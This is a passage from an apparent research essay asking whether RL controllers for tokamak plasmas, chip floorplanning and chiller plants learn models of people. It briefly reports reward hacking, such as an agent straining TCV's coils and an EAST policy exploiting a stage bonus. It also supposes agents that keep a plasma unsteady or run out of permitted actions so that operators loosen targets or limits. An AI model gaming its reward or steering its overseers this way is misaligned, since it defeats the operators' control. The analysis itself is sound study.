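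Tracey and colleagues tried to make this method accurate and fast enough for routine use. For a plasma that only had to keep its shape, they made the scoring stricter, so that only a perfect match received the full score. This cut the simulated shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. The same change made training on the snowflake fail, because a policy that had not yet found the second X-point scored close to zero whatever it did. When they introduced the stricter scoring in a second phase of training, the error in the X-points' positions fell from 0.67 to 0.29 centimetres. They also divided long pulses into pieces and started different simulators from different pieces, which shortened training on one task from 40 hours to about 10.

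The improvements did not always lead to better control of the real plasma. In the shape-holding task, the policy with stricter scoring had half the error of an otherwise similar policy in simulation, but a larger error on TCV (0.86 centimetres against 0.70). Tracey and colleagues suspect that the real plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training. The new snowflake policy tracked its X-points about twice as closely as the 2022 policy, but lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over.

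A policy can evidently fit the simulator more closely than the simulator fits the tokamak. The simulator's approximations reflect what physicists thought they could leave out. A policy may depend on those omissions, but it cannot detect that a person made them.

### Rewards that left something out

Some policies found solutions that their designers had not intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an account by Martin Riedmiller, a DeepMind researcher on the TCV project. An agent had earned reward by using the auxiliary coils in a way that strained the machine and that no engineer would have chosen. The team removed the agent's access to those coils and retrained it.

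In a milder case, Degrave and colleagues rewarded a policy only for holding the plasma's position and current. The policy made the plasma almost round, which removes the vertical instability. This solved the stated problem well but would be useless to a physicist who wanted to study tall plasmas.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, to take a small plasma leaning on the inner wall and grow it into one with two X-points. Almost every version they trained stretched the plasma much faster than the requested ramp allowed. Adishchev and colleagues argue that the policy was finding a smoother and more stable transition. However, the policy could earn at most one point per step for tracking, and reaching the second stage added another full point. This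 bonus also outweighed any temporary loss of tracking points, so the behaviour doesn't show that the requested ramp was a bad one.

None of these policies needed information about what the engineers had intended. When engineers disapproved of a policy's behavior, they changed only the reward or shortened the list of coils for the next one. When a policy is trained from scratch, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

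### What varies while the policy trains

People shaped the design of the 2022 system throughout, but a policy can learn about people only if they cause something to vary and its inputs show some sign of that variation.

| What people decided | During training | Among the policy's inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula and termination limits | The same in every simulated pulse | No |
| Layout of coils and vessel | The same in every simulated pulse | Only through its effects |
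| Ranges for resistivity, pressure and current peaking | A new draw for each pulse | Only through its effects |
| Target current and shape | Often change during a pulse, but follow the same plan in each | Yes |
| When to stop a pulse early | Only the programmed limits do this | No |

The fixed items shape what the policy does, but they give it nothing to infer. A current limit has the same effect whether it was set by a cautious engineer or by the melting point of copper. The random draws carry information about past TCV experiments, but only as a range of plasma properties.

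The targets are the only human choice that is both an input to the policy and changes over time. Each policy trained on a single plan, so it could learn which targets tend to follow which, and that would be a human trace. Tracey and colleagues tested how far one policy depended on its plan. With the plasma current set 10 kiloamperes higher, it still scored 95 out of 100. With the whole shape 20 centimetres lower, it scored only 34. Part of that drop must come from unfamiliar physics, so dependence on the plan can't explain all of it. The targets are also fixed goals in the earlier sense, because a point on the outline has coordinates and needs no interpretation.

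The simulation included no operators. Even if it had, the policy would have had almost no incentive to anticipate their reactions. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and the policy takes 2,000 steps in that time. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of a reward that far ahead to almost nothing.

Newer work removes much of the information in the plan. Adishchev and colleagues drew the final current, density and shape at random for each training pulse, so that one policy could follow many plans. In 1,024 simulated tests, it formed the two X-points in 86 per cent of cases and kept them to the end in 58 per cent. Such a policy could still pick up the range of values that physicists consider worth trying and their habit of drawing ramps as straight lines.

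### TORAX and machines with no past

The newest training environments also cover more of the physics. TORAX, an open simulator that Google DeepMind released in May 2024, computes what FGE leaves out: how heat and current spread between the centre of the plasma and its edge. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, used it to train a policy for a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. The policy's inputs are three actuator settings, two measurements and two targets, but not the time. The targets stayed fixed in some training pulses and jumped or wandered at random in others. Choi and colleagues then changed the physics model without retraining the policy, and it still steered the plasma towards its targets. When they added an error to one measurement, the policy adjusted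 its actuators in response, which a policy that had only memorised a sequence of commands for each target would not have done.

Google DeepMind is also working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), their October 2025 agreement formalised work that had begun four years earlier. The company then expected to have SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. OODA Loop's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Partners with Google DeepMind* adds that the partners planned to run millions of virtual experiments in TORAX before SPARC was fully on. They also hope to find new ways of controlling the plasma in real time.

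A tokamak that has never run has no records of how people ran it, so a policy for its first pulses has to be trained in simulation or on data from other machines. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) used simulation to train a policy for the end of a SPARC pulse, when the plasma current has to fall safely to zero. The training environment combined physics equations with a network trained on simulations of SPARC. Users specify the limits that the policy must stay within. The paper recommends using the policy to prepare a library of ramp-downs that people can check before the machine uses them.

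### Learning from pulses that people planned

For some problems, no simulator is both fast and accurate enough, so researchers use offline data. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive but decided against it because they doubted that the records were varied enough, and there were few or no records of new plasma shapes. Two groups of researchers have used the archive at DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States.

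Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, dealt with a fault in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often causing a disruption. They labelled stretches of past pulses as stable or unstable from the signal of a magnetic sensor. A network then learned to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 thousandths of a second ahead, and this predictor became the training environment. At each step the program drew a plasma state from the records and the policy chose a heating power and a shape. The predictor returned a normalised pressure $\beta_N$ and a tearing likelihood $T$, and the reward was

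$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k,\\ k-T & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $k$ sets how much risk the policy accepts. In a comparison pulse under a conventional controller, the plasma tore and then disrupted after 3.1 seconds. Policies with $k$ at 0.5 and 0.7 both sustained the plasma to the planned end of the pulse. The most cautious policy, with $k=0.2$, failed. It kept lowering the heating power until it reached a minimum that people had set to stop the plasma from slipping into a state of poorer confinement. When an instability approached at 5.5 seconds, the policy could not reduce the power any further. The minimum had not been included in training. Including its value, even without the reason for it, would have let the policy learn to leave room for later power cuts.

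Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, made greater use of the same archive. They trained 25 networks on about 16,000 pulses, recorded over more than a decade, to predict how a plasma evolves under given actuator settings. These networks have a memory, which the policy receives as an extra input. The starting states and target profiles used to train the policy also came from the archive, so the policy trained on goals that physicists had pursued.

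People left at least two kinds of trace in such records. The first is where they chose to operate. The 25 networks predict most reliably in conditions that physicists visited often and disagree more elsewhere. Sonker and colleagues used a randomly chosen network for each practice pulse, so outcomes vary more where the networks disagree. Because the penalty grows with the square of the tracking error, this variation lowers the average reward, and training mildly favors policies that stay in conditions people have visited.

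The second is timing. Pulses begin with a ramp-up, in which the current rises, and continue with a flat-top, in which it stays level. The networks' memory separated the two phases clearly. The phases differ physically, but people also schedule them. Telling a policy how much time had passed improved its score for controlling the plasma's rotation from −383 to −316, where zero is perfect. With the memory, the score was −299. In a second test environment, which used a different kind of network as the predictor, adding elapsed time made the score worse (−418 against −372), while the memory still improved it (−345). Some of the benefit of elapsed time in the first environment may therefore have come from a quirk of its predictor. It's impossible to tell from the archive alone how much of the rest came from physicists' schedules, because plasmas also change over time by themselves.

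A predictor may also learn correlations that come from operators' foresight rather than from physics. Suppose operators usually cut the heating when they hear that a wall component is malfunctioning, and that these pulses often end badly anyway. A network without data on the wall would learn that low heating precedes trouble, and a policy trained on its predictions would avoid low heating. The operators' knowledge would then influence the policy, even though the policy doesn't represent the operators.

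Both predictors receive the actuator settings as inputs and predict only the plasma, so they do not have to forecast what people do. A network that also predicted the next settings would be a behavioural model, because it would be learning how operators and their control programs behave. On DIII-D, Seo and colleagues' policy runs without its predictor, but Sonker and colleagues install a compressed copy of their predictor's memory alongside the policy, including any traces of past operating practice it contains. They have tested this combination in two pulses, with typical errors of about 20 per cent of the target for rotation and about half the target for electron temperature. These tests mainly show that the method can run on a real tokamak.

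Researchers still decide what these controllers should aim for. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes PACMAN, a Princeton framework that its developers tried in five experiments on a real machine. In PACMAN, AI makes split-second decisions while people set the goals. Degrave and colleagues suggested that people could in future supply targets during a pulse, and Tracey and colleagues proposed updating policies with data from real pulses.

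Together those two changes would bring more information about people into training. For example, an operator on a long-pulse machine might raise the target current whenever the plasma looked steady, so the targets would depend on how the policy had behaved. If higher currents were harder to hold, a policy that trained on such pulses and looked many seconds ahead could get more reward by keeping the plasma slightly unsteady so that the operator left the target alone. This could not happen with Choi and colleagues' random targets, because the policy cannot affect them.

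## Chip floorplanning and what human-made designs reveal

Nobody adjusts a circuit while a placement agent is arranging it, so the agent does not need to anticipate an operator's actions. But people made almost everything it works on. Engineers designed the circuit, and others wrote the software that prepared it for the agent.

Chip designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. A block's netlist is the list of its components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. The rest are macros, much larger units such as memories, and a block may have a few hundred. Floorplanning mainly means deciding where the macros go, because existing software can place the standard cells afterwards. A good floorplan keeps the wires short, which saves power and helps signals arrive on time,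 and avoids sending more wires through any area than it can hold. Engineers could spend months on a floorplan, and often waited up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate a single attempt.

### Placing macros one at a time

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent at Google to do the job. Google later named the system AlphaChip. It divides the empty block into a grid, averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns, and places one macro per step, starting with the largest. At each step the agent receives the netlist, the positions of the macros already placed, the macro to place next and some facts about the manufacturing technology. It then chooses a grid cell. A mask removes every cell where the macro would overlap another one or make the area more than 60 per cent full.

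After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells, which other software has already grouped into a few thousand clusters. This program treats connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart. Only then does the agent receive a reward other than zero. For a placement $p$ of a netlist $g$, it is

$$R_{p,g}=-\text{Wirelength}(p,g)-\lambda\,\text{Congestion}(p,g)-\gamma\,\text{Density}(p,g).$$

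The wirelength term adds up an estimate for every net, which is a set of points that have to be wired together. The estimate for net $i$ is roughly half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its points:

$$\text{HPWL}(i)=(\max x-\min x+1)+(\max y-\min y+1).$$

A net that joins the points (1,1), (4,2) and (3,6) therefore counts as 4 + 6 = 10. Congestion measures how much of the wiring capacity a rough routing uses in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how full the fullest cells are. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 0.01. This formula is a quick substitute for the power, timing and area that the design software would eventually report. Training takes tens of thousands of placements, and computing the real figures for each one would take too long.

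The agent processes the netlist with a graph network, which keeps a list of numbers for each component and each connection. In each round, the network updates each connection's numbers using those of the two components it joins, then updates each component's numbers using the average of its connections. After several rounds, a component's numbers also reflect its neighbourhood in the circuit.

In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) looked for a network that would work on unfamiliar circuits by first training it to predict the reward of finished placements. They collected 2,000 placements for each of five netlists from policies at various stages of training, so none of the 10,000 examples was a human layout. The agent then trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and for up to six more hours on each new block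 it had to place.

On a processor it had never seen, the pre-trained agent put the standard cells in the middle and the macros around them, much as an experienced engineer would. It found this arrangement by optimizing for shorter wires, so a layout that looks human is poor evidence that an agent has learned anything about humans.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the agent's layouts of five TPU blocks with the layouts Google's engineers had made for production. The slowest signal was less late in the agent's layout of every block, but the total lateness of all signals was greater in three of the five. The agent's wires were shorter in three blocks and less than half a per cent longer in the other two.

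### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then tested Google's released code for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They had to reconstruct two parts that Google had released only in compiled form. They compared AlphaChip with several alternatives, including simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Annealing scored better on Google's own proxy measure in four of six cases. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip once commercial software had completed and measured the layouts.

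Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined these results with an unpublished study from inside Google. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also alleged that most of the inputs and some critical steps were withheld from the 2021 paper.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not run their method. They said the group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. The group had also collected experience with 26 processes instead of Google's 512, stopped some runs too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies. They added that Markov had co-written the unpublished study without disclosing it, and that a Google committee had found that the study's data did not support its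 conclusions.

AlphaChip's developers drew their own evidence from Google's chips. In a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. *Nature* reviewed the 2021 paper a second time, upheld it and published an addendum in 2024.

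The San Diego group answered most of the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). They used the pre-trained network that Google had since released, ran 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended training and added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved the annealing. Annealing had the best proxy score in six of nine cases, and versions of AlphaChip had the best in the other three, but AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in six of the nine. On the two larger designs, the human layouts were better than AlphaChip's in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computing time, about 21,500 processor-hours for one design, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial program. Pre-training helped on a design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed, but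 annealing still scored slightly better. As of November 2025, the group knew of no outsiders who had published a reproduction of the original claims.

Google's deployments show that AlphaChip makes layouts good enough to manufacture. The evidence that it beats strong conventional methods comes from blocks that outsiders can't examine, and the public tests mostly suggest that it doesn't. Regardless of how it ranks, the deployments show that the task doesn't require a model of the engineers who used to do it, because the agent placed blocks of working chips without learning from human layouts.

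### Coordinates from a commercial tool

One part of the dispute illustrates leakage through artifacts. Before AlphaChip starts, a commercial program turns the engineers' description of a circuit into logic gates and estimates where each gate will go. The 2021 paper didn't mention that AlphaChip's preparation software used these estimates. TILOS's *Our Progress*, a chronology of the San Diego group's work, notes that outsiders discovered this when Google released its cell-grouping code in June 2022.

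The coordinates could contain a lot of information. In the San Diego tests, a commercial placer positioned the macros before the program estimated where the gates would go. The coordinates therefore reflected a complete solution to the problem the agent was about to attempt, produced by software whose developers had built in their own ideas of a good layout.

The agent never received the coordinates, as Goldie and colleagues emphasise. The coordinates could influence it only through the clusters. The grouping software first divided the cells so as to cut few connections, which can leave clusters of very uneven size, and then used the coordinates to even them out. The agent received each cluster as a single component with a size and connections. So which gates the commercial tool had placed near each other could affect the agent's inputs, even though those inputs included no coordinates.

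In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the real coordinates with a single point shared by every component. They tried three such points for one processor design. The finished wiring was 7 to 10 per cent shorter with the real coordinates.

Goldie and colleagues objected that a pile of components in one corner is false information rather than no information, and that it makes the software produce absurd clusters. In their own test on one TPU block, they skipped the step that used coordinates and told the grouping software to make more even clusters from the start. Wirelength was 5,133 without the coordinates and 5,176 with them, and total lateness was about 5 per cent worse. Google has since removed the step from its production process.

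The 2025 study included both kinds of test, on a 7-nanometre version of the same processor:

| Coordinates used to group the cells | Wiring after routing (mm) | Proxy cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| From the commercial tool | 1,026 | 0.965 |
| All at the centre | 985 | 0.933 |
| All at the lower left | 952 | 0.925 |
| All at the upper right | 993 | 0.939 |
| None | 975 | 0.986 |

The real coordinates now gave the longest wiring. Chance explains some of this, because the wiring length varied from 985 to 1,027 millimetres across nine repeated runs with the real coordinates. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the coordinates helped. The proxy cost was highest with no coordinates, but regrouping the cells also changes how the program calculates that cost, so wiring length is the better measure. The 2023 and 2025 tests differ in code version, length of training and manufacturing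 technology. It isn't clear which of these differences removed the earlier effect, or whether that effect was partly chance.

These tests measure whether the coordinates were useful to the agent, but the clusters could have contained information about the coordinates even if the agent gained nothing from it. Checking for that information would require trying to predict the coordinates from the clusters. Even if it was there, it could have given the agent only an indirect trace of the programmers' judgement, because the coordinates reflect how their placement program works.

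### What a netlist says about its designers

The agent receives the netlist directly, and the netlist records many more human decisions, such as how much memory to include, how many copies of a core to make and which units to connect. One of the San Diego group's test designs has four cores, and in another all 133 macros are the same size. An expert could use such facts to guess what software the designers had in mind and how much of their earlier work they had reused.

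AlphaChip gets less information than the expert, because it receives the type, size and connections of each component but not the names and comments in the engineers' code. Software rather than engineers chose most of the individual gates. A netlist reveals very little about the human economy, although, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues, chip-making as a whole depends on that economy.

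Still, what the agent learns on some blocks helps it with others. Its first attempts at new blocks improved as Mirhoseini and colleagues increased the number of practice blocks from 2 to 5 and then to 20. Some of what it learned must be geometry that would apply to any circuit, but some could be Google's design habits, for example if its engineers tended to surround each computing unit with identical memories. In the 2025 study, Google's pre-trained network did better on an outside processor than a network that Cheng and colleagues had pre-trained on shifted and mirrored copies of that processor. This suggests that much of what the network learned from Google's blocks was useful on circuits that Google's engineers had not designed.

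An agent might go further and try to work out what the designers wanted. Shah and colleagues took this step in simulated rooms, where their algorithm inferred from an intact vase that Alice disliked breaking vases. It could do so because the researchers had given it a rule connecting what people want with what they do.

The rule came from the theory of maximum causal entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the underlying principle: of all the probability distributions that fit the data, choose the most random one, since it assumes the least. Causal entropy measures the randomness of a person's actions, given only what the person could know when taking each of them. For someone with preferences $\theta$, the rule gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ as

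$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\theta(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the expected return according to those preferences, with a bonus for keeping later actions random. Alice usually does what suits her best, but she sometimes does something worse, and the worse it is, the less often she does it.

A simplified version of the room shows how the inference works. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally long paths, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she avoids it half the time, and it survives all five crossings with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. If she would lose two units of reward by breaking it, she avoids it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent, and it survives all five crossings with probability 53 per cent. An intact vase is therefore about 17 times as likely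 if she minds breaking it.

Now suppose that Alice is contrary and tends to do whatever she likes least. By the same calculation, an intact vase is 17 times as likely if she would enjoy breaking it as if she doesn't care. If she sleepwalks, so that her path doesn't depend on her preferences, an intact vase is no evidence about them. The state of the room is evidence about how Alice moved. To infer what she wanted from that, the algorithm needs an assumption about how her preferences affect her movements, which is already a small human model. Shah and colleagues had to supply this assumption before the algorithm could recover any preferences.

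A later version of the method needs less preparation. Considering every possible past is feasible only in toy environments, so in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained networks to represent the scene and simulate actions backwards in time. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. But the snapshot came from a policy that was already optimal for that skill, so the behaviour reflected the goal much more closely than it would for a team of engineers with a deadline.

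AlphaChip has no such assumption built in, and floorplanning gives it no opportunity to learn one. To learn how designers' wishes affect their designs, it would need examples that show both, and an incentive to learn the connection. Its reward for a given placement is the same whatever the designers wanted, so in the terms of the earlier influence diagrams, their wishes have no value of information.

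### Putting engineers' judgement in on purpose

The proxy leaves out some of what engineers know. The 2025 results for a 45-nanometre design with 220 macros are a striking case:

| Who or what placed the macros | Proxy cost | Wiring after routing (m) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| Pre-trained AlphaChip | 0.97 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial program | 1.02 | 23.1 | 356 |
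| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | 322 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost of the four but the best timing. Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy ranks AlphaChip's own layouts, using 30 good placements of another design. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the proxy ordered the placements perfectly and 0 if it were no help, was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in 2023 because it left out placements with high proxy costs, which does make a correlation look weaker. They also cited a study of another placement program, Nvidia's AutoDMP, in which similar proxies tracked the final results.

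The formula may be missing something that experts know. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good placement also depends on the power supply, the space left around each macro and other electrical properties. It recommends learning the reward from experts' layouts. If a system copies the experts' moves instead, small errors build up over a long series of placements.

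Unlike AlphaChip's formula, a learned reward of this kind represents what engineers want from a layout, so it is a psychological model, though a very narrow one. Like the algorithm in Alice's room, the learning method depends on an assumption about how experts' wishes lead to the layouts they make. A learned reward also makes an engineer's visual inspection less informative, for the reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave about auditors, though the timing software remains a more independent check.

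Designers can also write human preferences into the reward by hand. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes an earlier system, MaskRegulate, whose reward favours regular arrangements. Because this preference is part of a fixed formula, the agent has no incentive to model the people who hold it.

Placement systems that use language models draw on far more information about people. *See it to Place it* (2026) combines a model trained on text and images with ChiPFormer, a specialised placer trained on records of earlier placements. *MAGE* (2026) also uses a model that reasons about text and images, and its subtitle describes its macro placement as "human-like". A system like the first includes a large model trained on material made by people, even if its specialised placer contains no information about them.

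Ricursive Intelligence, the company that AlphaChip's creators founded, has moved in the same direction and runs its chip-design platform on its own language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose variant trained on 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI used AI to help design Jalapeño, a chip for running its models, and halved the usual development time.

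One practical reason for the change is that placing macros is only one step in a long process, and much of the rest consists of reading specifications, writing code and finding mistakes in it. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, adds that most real designs stay inside chip companies and that their engineers' experience is hard to copy. Some start-ups therefore connect their agents to a customer's design software to collect the engineers' know-how as they work. The suggestions that engineers accept or change can give these agents paired examples of what engineers want and the corresponding designs, which AlphaChip never had.

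The goals given to chip-design AI are changing too. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified a chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification written by two human architects. Unlike the formula AlphaChip optimizes, a written specification needs interpreting, which gives an agent a reason to model the people who wrote it.

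## Cooling systems and process plants

Unlike a chip-placement agent, a cooling plant's controller keeps receiving new information about people, because the plant runs for years while they use the building it serves. The occupants switch on lights and computers in the morning and go home in the evening. Managers and engineers also influence the controller through the limits they set and the rules previously used to run the plant.

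### Chillers, towers and the rules that run them

In a large building, fans blow warm indoor air over coils of cold water. The water takes up the heat and flows back to the chiller plant, where chillers cool it again. A chiller works like a refrigerator, moving the heat into a separate loop of condenser water that runs through cooling towers outside. Some of this water evaporates in the towers and carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the refrigeration and cool the water with outside air alone.

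A plant can remove the same amount of heat in many ways. Running the cooling towers harder takes more power, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less. At one plant that Luo and colleagues studied, running one chiller used less electricity than running two when the heat load was about 700 kilowatts, but more when it was about 2,800 kilowatts. The combination that uses the least electricity also depends on the weather and the condition of the machines.

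In most plants, a sequence of operations selects among these options. This is the kind of rule-based program that ran the campus plant before the agent did, and it determines when each machine starts and stops and what its setpoints are. Such rules can contain information about people even without machine learning. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) describes a plant that cools nine buildings of an Australian university. Its rules keep the chilled water at about 6 °C during working hours and about 11 °C at other times. An engineer programmed those hours by hand, whereas a learning agent would have to infer them from the data.

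### Ten networks and a fifteen-minute forecast

DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to build the agent in Luo and colleagues' study. The agent replaced the sequence of operations. Controllers inside the machines still worked to reach the setpoints.

The agent's $Q$ is a short-term forecast. Ten neural networks each receive the 50 observations and 12 proposed actions and predict 25 numbers. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The others are the highest or lowest values that 24 constrained measurements will reach in that time. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones.

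Every five minutes the agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of actions that respect the limits on the actions themselves. For each combination it computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten predictions. It discards the combination if, for any constrained measurement $c$ with upper limit $u$,

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c>u.$$

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the predictions average 44.6 °F. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the agent keeps the combination. If it is 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the agent discards it. From the remaining combinations, the agent usually picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, where $E$ is the predicted power. It would prefer 500 kilowatts with a deviation of 10 to 490 kilowatts with a deviation of 30. About one time in twenty, it explores by favouring a low $\mu_E-\sigma_E$ instead, which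 steers it towards uncertain options that might use less power. The networks retrain daily on all the data collected so far.

Luo and colleagues tested the agent for about three months at each of the two sites. The agent and the old rules ran the cooling system on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each ran about equally often on each day of the week. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The old rules were a fairly strong baseline, because engineers had tuned them before the trial. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run close to capacity and the agent has few choices.

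Some of the savings came from making the condenser water colder than the rules did. The agent also learned to correct for miscalibrated sensors. When a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, the agent set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F, although nobody had told it about the discrepancy. It could have learned the building's timetable the same way if the timetable affected which action was best and showed up in its inputs.

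### How little the occupants mattered to it

Neither condition held to any great extent. The engineers chose 50 of the plant's 176 available measurements, using their knowledge of cooling systems and a calculation of how strongly each input affected the predictions. Luo and colleagues describe the inputs as sensor readings such as temperatures, flow rates and equipment status, and do not mention a clock or calendar. The networks also have no memory. If the sensors showed the same values on a Sunday afternoon and just before the Monday rush, the agent would make the same forecast both times.

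A timetable is even less useful because most actions take effect within 5 to 15 minutes, and over that time the current load is a good guide to the next one. The exception is the number of running chillers. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so before stopping one, the operator or controller has to know whether the rest can cope for that long. Knowing that a crowd arrives at nine would help with this decision. But the engineers took it away from the networks and gave it to hand-written rules, because learning over such different time scales was too hard.

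The networks could still pick up at most a weak trace of human activity. Because they were retrained every evening, their forecasts could shift a little as a university term began or ended. They had no reason to learn a model of human behaviour, because people rarely react to a change in water temperature within 15 minutes. The test design would also have hidden slower reactions, such as hypothetical office workers bringing out portable coolers after two warm days in a row, because the agent was never in control for two consecutive days.

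The agent counts everything within a fixed 15-minute window equally and ignores whatever comes after. Luo and colleagues give several reasons for using a fixed window instead of discounting, one of which is that facility managers find it easier to understand. A window this short also removes nearly all of the agent's incentive to anticipate what people will do.

Musgrave and colleagues instead gave their agent a forecast of the load for the next 24 hours. A separate network produces the forecast from the past seven days of demand and from temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine. The agent plans for the whole day, carries out only the first step and then plans again with a new forecast. Over a two-month evaluation, it used 28 per cent less energy than control by the university's rules. A simpler agent, which was given only recent consumption and planned one step at a time, saved 20 per cent.

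The forecast also includes the effects of weather, and planning ahead may help by itself, so the difference of 8 percentage points doesn't measure the value of knowing people's habits. Still, a human trace is clearly useful to this system. The trace is also easy to find because most of it is in the forecasting network, which engineers could inspect or replace without retraining the whole controller from scratch. A forecast of load doesn't need to represent anyone's choices, so it remains in the weakest grade.

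### Eighty-three limits and who wrote them

The facility managers had more influence on the campus agent than the occupants did. Together with Trane and the managers, Luo and colleagues drew up 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. A simple one says that a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42 °F. One of the more complicated ones limits a temperature $t$ by

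$$t\le\min\bigl(C,\;3+g(x)\bigr).$$

Here $g$ falls in a straight line as the measurement $x$ rises, and it stays level beyond either end. The ends of the line and the cap $C$ are a mixture of measurements and values that the managers chose and could change later. In a made-up example, $x$ is the outdoor temperature, and $g$ falls from 48 at 60 degrees to 42 at 80 degrees. On a 70-degree day, $g$ is 45, and adding 3 puts the limit at 48. On an 80-degree day, the limit is 45. The cap $C$ keeps the limit from rising too far in cool weather.

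A rule like this reflects the managers' experience of running the building, but the agent only has to obey it.

The managers had never had to state their requirements so precisely. They could tell at once whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very hard to list every possible fault in advance. Some of their constraints contradicted each other, so at times the agent had no permitted action and the old rules took over. At other times the engineers noticed that the old rules were doing things the agent was forbidden to do. Each time, they worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

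People were therefore changing the agent's limits in response to what it did. An agent that planned several weeks ahead could in principle have gained from this, for example by deliberately running out of permitted actions so that the engineers would loosen a limit. This agent planned only 15 minutes ahead, so it had no incentive to do that.

An alternative to the formulas is to train a network on the managers' verdicts, which managers find easy to give. Such a network would be a small psychological model, because it would predict whether a manager would approve of a situation. The tedious negotiation over 83 constraints kept such a model out of the system. Luo and colleagues suggest something close to this alternative as future work, in which direct human feedback would make it easier to teach the agent how to behave in a new building.

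### Throwing away the old controller's records

The agent could also have learned from the engineers who wrote the old rules. When the project began, less than a year of records from the sequence of operations was available, and those records contained about ten times as much data as the agent later produced.

These records turned out to be poor training data. The rules were deterministic and many of the actions never changed, so the networks learned to ignore the actions and predict energy use from the other readings. If the rules always start another pump when the load is high, for example, the records can't show how much of the extra electricity is due to the pump and how much to the load. A network that ignores pumps can predict such records well but is useless for deciding how many to run. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from days when the agent was in control and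 its exploration had varied the actions. This removed most of what the networks could have learned about the habits of the people who wrote the old rules, but the data still reflected the building's occupants.

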